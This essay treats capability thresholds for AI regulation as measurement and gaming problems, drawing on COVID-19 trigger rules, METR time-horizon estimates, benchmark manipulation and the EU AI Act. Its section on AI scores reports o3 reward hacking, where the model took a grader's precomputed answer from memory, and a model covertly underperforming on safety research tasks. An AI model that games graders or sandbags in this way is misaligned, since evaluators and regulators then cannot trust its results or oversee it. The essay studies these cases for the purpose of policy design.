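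As an illustration for AI, imagine a rule that takes effect when a model's true 50% time horizon exceeds 16 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so

standard deviation = (ln 66 − ln 5.3) / 3.92 ≈ 0.64

distance to the threshold = (ln 16 − ln 12) / 0.64 ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

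A normal variable lies more than 0.45 standard deviations above its mean about 33% of the time, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the true horizon exceeds 16 hours, even though the estimate is a quarter below that.

This figure is rough. The interval extends further above 12 hours than below it, and its midpoint on the logarithmic scale is nearly 19 hours. Centring the distribution there would raise the chance to about 60%. The calculation also treats METR's interval as a probability range for the true value and leaves out what the general trend suggests about a new model.

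We can use the simple version to convert the cost ratio into the reading at which a regulator should act. The last column assumes a more precise test, with a 95% interval that extends only a factor of two in each direction.

| Cost of a missed crossing relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance exceeds | Reading that triggers action | Reading with the better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 21 hours | 19 hours |
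| 1 | 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 | 33% | 12 hours | 14 hours |
| 4 | 20% | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| 9 | 10% | 7 hours | 10 hours |

Two regulators who agree about the danger and trust the same measurement could reasonably set triggers at 7 and 21 hours because they weigh false alarms against missed crossings differently. If they argued only about the hours, they might never discover that difference. The last column shows the value of better measurement. With the better test, a cautious regulator can wait until 10 hours instead of 7 and disrupt fewer harmless models.

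### How early to warn

A trigger set at the dangerous level itself leaves no time to respond. If a metric doubles every d months and safeguards take r months to put in place, the metric will grow by a factor of 2^(r/d) in the meantime. The warning therefore has to come at

warning level = danger level / 2^(r/d)

The Imperial team followed the same logic. Britain could have provided about 5,000 intensive-care beds, but the team urged the government to act before COVID-19 admissions to intensive care exceeded 200 a week.

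For a second illustration, suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 167 hours (one working month), though nobody has shown that it does. If safeguards take nine months and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons will double 2.5 times before the safeguards are ready. The warning level is therefore 167 / 2^2.5, or about 30 hours. METR reported a horizon of about a work week in November 2026, so on this trend the trigger would have fired six or seven weeks before that report.

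The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table uses doubling times of 4.3 months (Moss's estimate of the recent rate) and 6.5 months (the middle of the original METR paper's range).

| Time to put safeguards in place | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 103 hours | 121 hours |
| 9 months | 30 hours | 39 hours | 64 hours |
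| 18 months | 5 hours | 9 hours | 24 hours |

A regulator who relied on the older trend would have set the warning level at 64 hours, expecting nine months' notice. At the recent pace, that level gives about five months. The formula should therefore use the fastest growth that is reasonably likely, and someone should recalculate the level whenever the trend changes.

If four months can pass between measured releases, the horizon may cross the warning level just after one measurement and go unnoticed until the next. Adding those four months to the response time lowers the warning level from 30 hours to about 14. Measurement error lowers it further. A regulator who wants to act on a 10% chance that the level has been crossed, using a test as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, would set the trigger at about 6 hours, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February 2026.

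Adding margins in this way eventually sets the threshold so low that models have already crossed it before anyone adopts it. Preparing safeguards in advance is a better remedy. If this cuts a developer's response time from nine months to three, the basic warning level rises from 30 hours to 94. No improvement in testing could raise it as much, because even with a perfect measurement at 30 hours, the developer would still need nine months to respond.

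### Separate levels and repeated readings

A metric that hovers around a single threshold can switch a policy on and off repeatedly. *Evaluation of the US Definitions for Coronavirus Disease 2019 Community Risk Levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues, 2023) found that the Community Levels changed frequently, particularly in small and rural counties, where a few patients can change a rate sharply. In 2023 the CDC replaced them with levels based on hospital admissions alone. It had found that admissions trailed cases by only about a day, so the change reduced lead time only slightly, but admissions in a small county can still fluctuate.

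Separate "on" and "off" levels, as in the Imperial design, reduce this switching, but they also make false alarms last longer because the metric has to fall further before the restrictions end. A minimum stay has a similar effect. Austin's rule used one threshold in both directions but kept the city in each stage for at least two weeks. The median of 14 red days in the simulations equals this minimum, so in many of them the metric may have fallen below the threshold sooner.

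The capability of the best AI models rarely falls, so an "off" level would mainly protect against corrections to the measurement. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some time horizons by up to 20%. A model first measured at 17 hours could have dropped to 13.6. That would have released it from a rule with a single threshold at 16 hours, but not from one that stayed in force until the measurement fell below an "off" level of 12. Whether to release the model should depend on why the number changed. If METR had fixed a mistake, keeping the restrictions would prolong a false alarm.

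Repeating a test can reduce both false alarms and missed crossings. Suppose a single test flags 20% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Requiring two positive results out of three cuts false alarms to about 10% and catches about 90% of dangerous models. Requiring three out of three cuts false alarms to under 1% but catches only 51% of dangerous models.

These gains assume that the tests' errors are independent. Most of the uncertainty in a time horizon comes from the choice of tasks, so another run on the same tasks would repeat the same bias, which a fresh set could reveal. Waiting also uses up lead time. If a regulator waits six months for two more model releases to confirm a crossing, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the frontier model's horizon will have more than tripled by the time the regulator acts. Testing the same model on three different task sets at once would avoid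 most of that delay, but someone has to build the other two sets before the first alarm.

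## Guarding against gaming

Repeating a measurement reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help against someone who wants the number to be wrong. People can game a trigger in three ways. They can falsify the number, as a health office would by deleting cases from its report. They can change what the number counts, for example by redefining a case as a patient with symptoms. Or they can improve the number without changing the underlying situation, as a district does if it tests fewer people. Falsifying data is usually illegal, but the other two methods often aren't, so a company's own lawyers might approve them.

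Accusations of gaming were common during the pandemic, but honest mistakes could look like gaming to outsiders. In autumn 2020 England's public health agency left 15,841 cases out of its daily counts for about a week because a spreadsheet had run out of rows. Lombardy's inflated R also came from badly kept records, and that error hurt the region.

### Two accusations of falsified data

In March 2021 Italian police placed officials of Sicily's health department under house arrest. Blitz Quotidiano reported that they were accused of altering the numbers of positive cases and tests sent to the Istituto Superiore di Sanità, and so influencing which restrictions applied. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors cited phone intercepts in alleging that between November and March about half a dozen officials had spread the reporting of cases and deaths over several days to avoid visible spikes.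 The region's health minister, Ruggero Razza, resigned. He denied giving false information to keep Sicily out of the red zone, said that every case and death had been reported, and pointed out that the region had often imposed stricter rules than the national government.

Sicily was an orange zone at the time. According to Il Globo, any region with more than 250 new cases per 100,000 residents in a week automatically became a red zone, where restaurants and most shops had to close. For Sicily, that was about 12,000 cases a week. Moving 500 cases from Monday's report to Wednesday's would not have changed the weekly total, while moving them from Sunday's to the following Monday's would have lowered one week's total and raised the next. Officials could therefore have kept a region below the threshold for a week or so by delaying cases, but to keep it there longer they would have had to leave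 cases out permanently.

The case looked weaker a year later. BlogSicilia's *La dirigente indagata torna al suo posto e anche col massimo dell'indennità* (2022) reports that officials were originally accused of underreporting deaths and infections to avoid the red zone, but that Palermo prosecutors took a different view because deaths did not affect a region's colour. The department's former head told them that her office had suggested classing Sicily as at risk before the data required it. By April 2022 a court had lifted her suspension and the region had put her in charge of another department, though she was still under investigation. Razza had been back in office since June 2021. The affair is better evidence that officials had a motive and an opportunity than that anyone evaded a red zone.

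Florida had a similar dispute. The manager of the state's COVID-19 dashboard, dismissed in May 2020, said superiors had pressed her to alter figures to support reopening. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found her claims unsubstantiated and cleared the officials of some of them. The inspector general worked for the department, so the investigation was not fully independent, but two years of inquiry produced no evidence of falsified counts.

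### Counts that vary too little

Statisticians can look for falsified numbers without access to the records behind them. Russia gave them a good reason to try. On 8 May 2020 its public health agency, Rospotrebnadzor, issued guidelines that let regions reopen in three phases. A region needed enough testing and at least half of its hospital beds for infectious patients free. It also needed a low value of a "coefficient of spread", calculated as

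coefficient = new cases in the last four days / new cases in the four days before

The limit on the coefficient was 1 for the first phase, 0.8 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The coefficient resembles R but doesn't correct for delays, testing or weekends. To keep it at 0.5, a region would have to halve its cases every four days. Even at an R of 0.6, about the level of Germany's first lockdown, halving takes a week. A small region could reach 0.5 by luck, with eight cases in one period and four in the next. A large region would have found it easier to manipulate its reported case counts than to halve its actual cases that quickly.

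Suppose a region actually has 100 cases a day. If it holds back 20 a day for four days, it reports 320 cases, down from 400 in the previous four days, and the coefficient is 0.8. To stay at 0.8 for the next four days, it can report only 256, so it must hold back another 144. After eight days it has 224 unreported cases. It must either report them later, which would push the coefficient up, or leave them out permanently.

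Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist, tested for manipulation in *Underdispersion in the reported Covid-19 case and death numbers may suggest data manipulations* (2022). If people fall ill independently of each other, daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A region that averages 100 cases a day should therefore have a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose it reports 99, 101, 100, 98, 102, 100 and 100 in one week. The differences from the mean are −1, 1, 0, −2, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 10, so

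variance = 10 / 6 ≈ 1.7

when chance alone should produce about 100. A week this smooth would occur about once in 50,000. With some 80 regions reporting all year, it should happen once in about 12 years. Real counts ought to vary even more than a Poisson distribution, because the virus spreads in clusters and laboratories close at weekends.

Kobak screened the World Health Organization's data for all countries and found 21, including Russia, whose counts varied significantly less than chance would produce. Estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) showed that most of these countries had severely undercounted their COVID-19 deaths. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (2020) reached a similar result with a different model. Algeria's counts were the most suspiciously smooth, and Russia's were again too smooth.

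An overworked office that enters exactly 100 records a day from a backlog would also produce flat counts, with no intention to deceive. Limited laboratory capacity is a less convincing explanation. If a laboratory runs 1,000 tests every day and a tenth are positive on average, the daily count of positives averages 100 and still has a variance of about 90. Kobak's test is therefore good evidence that the published figures were not raw daily counts, but it can't establish who smoothed them or whether the reopening rules were the reason. It would also miss an official who discards half the cases at random, because the remaining count varies as much as a true count of that size would.

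Another popular test uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers beginning with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. People who invent figures tend to use the digits more evenly. *Reliability of COVID-19 data and government policies* (2022) applied a digit test to national death counts and reported unexplained anomalies for Bangladesh and Pakistan. Pakistan's deviation grew when the researchers removed an obvious spike. They thought Ethiopia's numbers were too small to judge, since it never reported more than 49 deaths in a day. They also compared Pakistan's toll, 0.014% of its population, with Brazil's 0.3%, and inferred that Pakistan had greatly underreported deaths. They may be right, but Pakistan's population is much younger, so the comparison exaggerates any underreporting.

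In *Benford's Law and COVID-19 reporting* (2020), Koch and Okamura tested China's confirmed case counts, which many people distrusted, and found no evidence of manipulation. The digits matched Benford's law about as well as those of Italy and the United States. That doesn't show that China found most of its infections, since a country can miss most of them by testing few people and still report its confirmed cases honestly.

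It is also unclear whether epidemics should follow Benford's law. *Digit analysis for Covid-19 reported data* (2020), which examines China, Canada, the United States and France, acknowledges that no known theory requires it. Exponential growth produces the digit pattern the law predicts, but an epidemic under control does not grow exponentially. *COVID-19, flattening the curve, and Benford's law* (Lee, Han and Jeong, 2020) even proposed that a departure from the law could be a sign of successful control, in which case a regulator who used the test to detect fraud might accuse the regions that had best controlled the epidemic.

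### Posted kits counted as tests

Britain's testing targets are the best-documented case of changing what is counted. They were not triggers, because nothing followed automatically from hitting or missing them, but the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had staked his reputation on one. On 2 April 2020, when the country was doing about 10,000 tests a day, he promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced a daily total of 122,347.

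That total included 27,497 kits sent to people's homes and 12,872 sent to hospitals and other sites, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus: Target reached as UK tests pass 100,000 a day* (2020). Some of these kits would never come back. Such kits made up a third of the total, whereas a week earlier they had added only a few thousand tests a day. The government's website had first mentioned the counting rule on 28 April, two days before the deadline. John Newton, who led the testing programme, denied that the counting method had changed. He said officials counted tests that stayed within the programme's control when the laboratory ran them, and counted other tests when they left the programme.

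Posting a test kit doesn't mean anyone has been tested, although counting kits as they are sent out may be a sensible rule for managing a warehouse. Full Fact's *Did the government meet its Covid-19 test targets?* (2020) used revised data, published in July, to work out how many tests laboratories had processed on 30 April, and also checked later targets.

| Target | What the government reported | What a stricter count gives |
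|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tests a day by the end of April | 122,347, including 40,369 kits sent out | 83,143 processed; 100,000 not reached until 2 June |
| Capacity for 200,000 tests a day by the end of May | 205,634, including 40,000 antibody tests added on 29 May | About 166,000 without the antibody tests |
| Tests offered to all care homes for the elderly in England by 6 June | Kits provided to 8,984 homes | About 10,600 such homes existed, though some may have declined |

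The capacity target could also be met without detecting more current infections. When reported capacity first passed 200,000, laboratories were using less than half of it, and Full Fact doubted that the figure measured what the system could really do. The 40,000 antibody tests added two days before the deadline could not have shown who needed to stay at home, because antibody tests detect past infections.

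On 2 June Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, wrote to Hancock. Full Fact quotes his complaint that the figures seemed designed to make the testing total look as big as possible, "even at the expense of understanding". Hancock (2020) replied that his department had set up the programme very quickly to meet an urgent need, and had tried to produce statistics alongside it. The criticism was now on record, but the letter came a month after the announcement, and the public had to wait another month to see how many tests laboratories had processed.

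The target probably did some good. The department told Full Fact that it had "galvanised government", and even by the stricter count, laboratories processed about eight times as many tests at the end of April as at the beginning. Ministers could have sought that effect without the distortion by defining the metric on 2 April as tests with a result. Instead, they spoke at various times of tests, people tested and capacity. Those numbers were very different on 30 April, when only about 70,000 people were tested.

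### How AI scores rise without ability

Developers can raise a score without raising general ability, even unintentionally, by training on tasks like those in the test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for most of them rejected correct answers. Memorization therefore raised the score while bad tests lowered it, and nobody could say which error was larger.

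Time horizons are open to the same problem. METR's original task set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during much of 2025. Two more successes would raise the pass rate in that range by 14 percentage points. A public paper had also described each task in the set. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which developers train on anyway because customers pay for those skills. A model's horizon could therefore rise faster than its general ability even if its developer was not trying to raise it.

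A model can also satisfy the program that grades a task without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3, asked to write a faster program, instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already worked out and returned that. METR found such behaviour in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but in only eight of 1,087 runs on its larger set of tasks. It suspected that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because models could see how they would be scored.

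METR uses keyword searches and language models to look for suspicious behaviour in its runs, and staff also check by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. By default, METR counts a task as failed if the model exploited it.

That decision can change a time horizon substantially. In April 2026, METR used the same runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to estimate a 50% horizon of just under six hours when it counted exploited tasks as failures, and about 13 hours when it counted them as successes. A policy with an eight-hour threshold would have taken effect only under the second rule.

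The curve from the earlier section on time horizons explains why the effect is so large. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a slope β of 0.6, and suppose it turns one in five of its failures into passes by exploiting the grader. Its measured success rate reaches 50% where its honest rate is only 37.5%, because 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5. The measured horizon is then

4 × (1/0.375 − 1)^(1/0.6) ≈ 9.4 hours

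The curve is so flat at long task lengths that a small change in the pass rate becomes a large change in hours.

### Choosing the model, the setting and the date

Companies can pick which version of a model to submit. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and it came second. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score among them would on average have been about two standard errors above their true level, or about 20 points if each score had a standard error of ten points.

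A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much computing power it may use on each problem. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort and 41% at low effort. It was a different version, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap, but OpenAI called both versions o3. A policy with a 60% threshold would need to specify which version and effort setting it applied to.

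Gaming through timing is harder to document, because companies have many reasons to release a model on a given day. The EU AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which was an obvious reason to release a model in July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so it apparently didn't rush the release to gain the extra two years. Measurements can also arrive late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, and it warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a rule that relied on its chart would have missed all three.

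A model may also perform below its ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### When a high score becomes a cost

Nearly all documented cases of AI benchmark gaming raised scores, because developers have mostly used benchmarks to sell models. A regulatory trigger would give them a reason to lower scores, and they could often use the same methods in reverse. A company that once reported the best of 27 variants could report the worst. It could also test the model at low effort, give it poor tools, or submit a version trained to refuse hacking tasks, which would fail those tasks whether or not it was capable of them.

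Evaluators would also have to reverse their habit of looking mainly for inflated scores, such as those produced by memorised answers and exploited graders. Counting an exploited task as a failure is sensible when a company wants to advertise a high score. When a high score triggers policy, the same rule favours the company, because the model might have been able to do the task without the exploit and the run doesn't show whether it could. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. If there is no time for that, the evaluator can publish two scores, one counting the task as a failure and one counting it as a success, and a cautious regulator can act on the higher one.

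There is little evidence yet of AI companies pushing capability scores down, partly because few rules have given them a reason to. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them, because it could no longer rule this out. But about a week earlier, it had amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. This made its commitment somewhat easier to keep, and because Anthropic published the amendment, critics could point that out within days.

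A capability trigger would give AI developers an incentive to lower a number that regulators check under predictable conditions, much as emissions limits did for carmakers. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced pollution while the test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University detected the problem by putting instruments in the cars and driving them.

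Regulators can use marketing as evidence, because a company that advertises a high score to customers will struggle to defend a much lower one to the government. A rule could apply the threshold to the highest score a developer has published anywhere, unless the developer shows that the score was wrong. Companies might respond by publishing less, which would hurt researchers. But they would still have to persuade customers that the model was good, and investigators could read those claims too.

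### Defences and their costs

Independent measurement removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it requires staff, money and time. METR needs about 1,000 runs for each model, often with restarts when something breaks, and it skips some models because it can't keep up. An outside evaluator also depends on the developer for access before release and for help in getting good results, so a company that wants a low score can be slow or unhelpful without lying. A rule could count a missing result as crossing the threshold, which would give the company a reason to cooperate but would also penalise it for the evaluator's delays.

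Held-out tasks, which developers have not seen, protect against memorisation and let an evaluator check for it. A gap between results on public and private tasks, like the one Barry found for Claude Opus 4.6, identifies which results to examine, though it doesn't prove that anyone trained on the public tasks. But outsiders cannot check whether hidden tasks are fair, so they have to trust the evaluator. Tasks are also difficult to keep private, because the model's provider can see whatever the evaluator sends to it. For open-weight models, METR looks for a provider that agrees to retain no data. Hidden tasks also don't protect against a company that wants its model to score badly, since the model can fail without having seen the tasks beforehand.

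Auditing raw data can catch all three kinds of gaming if the auditor gets individual records rather than totals. In Britain, a simple breakdown of the 122,347 tests was enough. For AI, the raw data are transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model did. If a model exploits the grader in 2% of 1,000 runs, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has about an 87% chance of finding at least one exploit. Reading 100 logs of day-long tasks is slow, so METR uses software to flag suspicious ones first. The software may miss new tricks, so people should still read some transcripts chosen at random.

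Audits should also cover the test settings. An evaluator can compare the effort level, tools and number of attempts in the official test with those the company uses for its own work. If employees give the model ten times as much computing power as the official test allowed, the official score is probably too low. This comparison requires confidential business data, and companies will reasonably ask who else might see it.

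Statistical checks are easy to run but produce many false suspicions, so they are better for deciding where to audit than for deciding who has cheated. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest reports would flag about ten out of 200 honest countries. Kobak's test worked because each country had published hundreds of daily counts. A regulator of frontier AI may have only a few results a year from each company, too few to detect suspicious smoothness or a cluster of scores just under a threshold. It could instead compare each score with the score expected from other measurements. If models with similar index scores have horizons between 20 and 60 hours, the regulator should ask the company to explain a reported horizon of four hours. The company may have an innocent explanation, as did the countries whose digits broke Benford's law because their epidemics had stopped growing.

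Several measures are harder to game than one if no single trick changes them all. A time horizon and a combined index don't pair well, because testing the finished model at low effort lowers both. Training compute would pair better with either. Schuett and colleagues report that some specialists called compute thresholds gameable, while others valued them because outsiders can verify them. Both groups have a point, because a company can avoid the threshold by moving work into a stage of training that the law doesn't count, but it would struggle to hide thousands of chips running for months. Pretraining loss would be a weaker third measure, given Kaplan's point that developers can worsen it while giving up almost nothing.

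The hardest measure to lower artificially may be how much a company relies on its own model. If the model speeds up research, the company can lower that number only by using the model less, which gives up the advantage it was trying to protect. Records of internal use are confidential and hard to interpret, but a company that reports a weak model while giving it most of its programming work would have to explain the discrepancy.

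Adding measures increases false alarms if any one of them can trigger the policy. Suppose each of three measures wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent. About 27% of safe models would then trigger the policy. Requiring two measures to agree reduces the share to about 3%, but a developer could then avoid the policy by keeping its scores low on two of the three. A regulator could let one high reading prompt an audit and require two for anything more burdensome.

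None of these methods would have found an agreement between officials to report something they knew was false, which is what investigators in Sicily were looking for. Prosecutors there used phone intercepts. An AI regulator would more likely learn of such an agreement from an employee. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The fine is a modest deterrent for a company that would lose far more by delaying a release for a month. The chance that an employee will go to the authorities may deter it more.

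## Deciding what a crossing should set off

An honestly measured score above the threshold does not determine what anyone should do. The available policy designs differ most in what happens if nobody acts after the crossing.

### Four designs

A crossing can set off automatic action, as under Germany's emergency brake, or a mandatory review with a deadline, or it can only inform officials. It can also create a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the crossing counts as proof of something, such as that a model is dangerous, unless the regulated party shows otherwise.

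| Design | If nobody acts after a crossing | Who has to make a case | Effect of a false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | The restriction applies | Whoever wants an exception | A restriction that lasts until someone corrects the number |
| Rebuttable presumption | The duties apply | The regulated party | Duties that last until the party disproves the danger |
| Mandatory review | Nothing changes, but the reviewer has broken a rule | The reviewer | An unnecessary review |
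| Information only | Nothing changes | Whoever wants action | Anything from no effect to a bad decision |

The design also affects how willingly a developer cooperates. Under a mandatory review, a developer can delay the outcome by being slow to share test logs that the regulator needs. Under a presumption, the duties already apply, so the developer will quickly hand over any logs that help its case. It will still withhold logs that weaken its case, so the regulator also needs the power to demand them.

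Training compute can matter in court even if no law sets a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that judges could use it as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. The developer of an unusually large model would then struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Britain's autumn of discretion

On 21 September 2020 SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, recommended considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. That day the chief medical officers raised the national alert level from 3 to 4, meaning that transmission was high or rising exponentially. The new level did not automatically trigger any measures. The next day Boris Johnson asked people in England to work from home if they could, and ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m. England's second lockdown began on 5 November,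 more than six weeks after the advice. The Office for National Statistics estimated from a random survey that about 1 in 500 people in England had the virus in the week of the advice and about 1 in 90 in the last week of October.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this delay in its Module 2 report, published in November 2025. It found that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions and failed to decide in time, while weak measures let the virus keep spreading. In its view, a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary. The Inquiry also criticised the response in the spring, citing modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and many had begun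 to stay at home before the lockdown.

Scottish ministers also had discretion, and the Inquiry credited their quick, strict local measures with slowing the growth of cases that autumn. Discretion worked better where the people who held it were willing to act early, but a law cannot guarantee that they will be.

From 14 October, the government placed each area of England in one of three tiers of restrictions, but it published no case rate at which an area would enter or leave the top tier. Nottingham had a higher incidence than Liverpool when the system began, but Liverpool went into the top tier and Nottingham into the middle tier. Greater Manchester's leaders resisted the top tier for more than a week while they negotiated over support for businesses and workers. Talks collapsed on 20 October, when local leaders were asking for £65 million and ministers were offering £60 million. The restrictions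 took effect three days later. When the tiers returned in December, the government published five indicators, including case rates among people over 60 and pressure on hospitals, but again no thresholds.

Greater Manchester's leaders had good reason to bargain, since the decision was still open and their residents would bear the consequences. If ministers had set an incidence threshold and an amount of support per resident during the summer, the two sides would have had much less to negotiate in October. German states also bargained over their threshold, but in May, before anyone knew which districts would cross it in the autumn.

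An automatic rule based on English case counts might also have failed. The spreadsheet error hid nearly 16,000 cases in late September and early October, when ministers most needed the figures. The random survey wasn't affected. A mandatory review based on the survey could have required Johnson to adopt SAGE's advice within a week or publish his reasons for rejecting it. He could still have rejected the advice, but he couldn't have left the question open until the end of October.

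Automatic rules have also caused harm. Blank database fields put Lombardy in the red zone, and a committee, a minister and the region, which had a right to object, all missed the error because nobody checked the data behind the number. A review is therefore worth the delay only if the reviewer has the raw data and time to examine them.

Lombardy's mistake lost the region a week of trade, while England's delay let infections grow more than fivefold. This comparison supports automatic action when the restriction is short and easy to lift, but it is a weaker argument for automatic bans or permanent duties, which a company might spend years trying to undo. When an AI model crosses the threshold, a regulator could automate the least burdensome first steps, such as preserving test logs and admitting evaluators, and leave the more burdensome ones to a presumption or a review.

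### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category defined mainly by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this definition is hard to apply directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute, the notification may arrive before training ends.

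When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient method and its model scores far below the leading ones. The company could submit those scores, and the Commission would have to judge whether they reflect a weak model or weak testing. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, the classification stands. The duties still apply while the Commission decides, so a company gains little by filing a poor argument to delay them.

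Models below the line get no presumption of safety. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
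- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months at the earliest, and only with new, detailed reasons.

This second route is useful because ability does not always rise smoothly with compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, when early models could barely add or multiply until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Either way, a dangerous model could appear just below a threshold based on the average trend. But designation brings back the weakness of discretion, because someone has to notice the model, gather evidence and decide before the extra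 duties apply.

Under the Act's timetable, the main change due in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

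A crossing triggers fairly moderate requirements. Developers must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but they may still release it. A crude metric is easier to accept when a false alarm leads to extra testing and paperwork than when it keeps a product off the market.

The Act's rules on reporting incidents are less practical. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of escalation criteria on ten incidents and uses the results to examine existing laws. One of the Act's triggers is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A developer can't detect such a breach in its own data without first working out what would count as a breach of each obligation. California's SB 53 sets clear figures, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but would miss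 a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm without reaching either figure. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's approach to computer failures at banks, which uses several moderate figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

They also found that harm must usually occur before either AI law triggers a response. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. Under international health rules, by contrast, a country must immediately report even a single case of smallpox. A capability threshold is meant to give this kind of early warning, but it can do so only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it.

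### How Anthropic's threshold outgrew its tests

AI companies have written most of the existing capability thresholds. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reported in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that such if-then commitments had led companies to hire more people for security and safety, because that work might one day delay the next model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented case. The company's early tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Its first policy called for a safety margin to cover a sixfold scale-up between tests, but in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this margin with confidence. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit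 for both admissions, but the longer interval made it easier to miss a crossing.

By 2025 Painter was warning that it was becoming difficult to make tasks that were hard enough. METR had spent months building research tasks that took experts a full working day, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. Painter suggested that companies might have to base their thresholds on other evidence, such as how much they used AI in their research.

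In February 2026 Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, so the safeguard no longer depended on a disputed judgement about whether the model had crossed.

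Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, relies on published safety goals and on Risk Reports covering all the models the company deploys. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also included procedures for external review of those reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. An April update had stressed that the company remained free to pause development even where the policy didn't require it. That freedom is welcome, but a pause left to the company's discretion isn't triggered by the policy.

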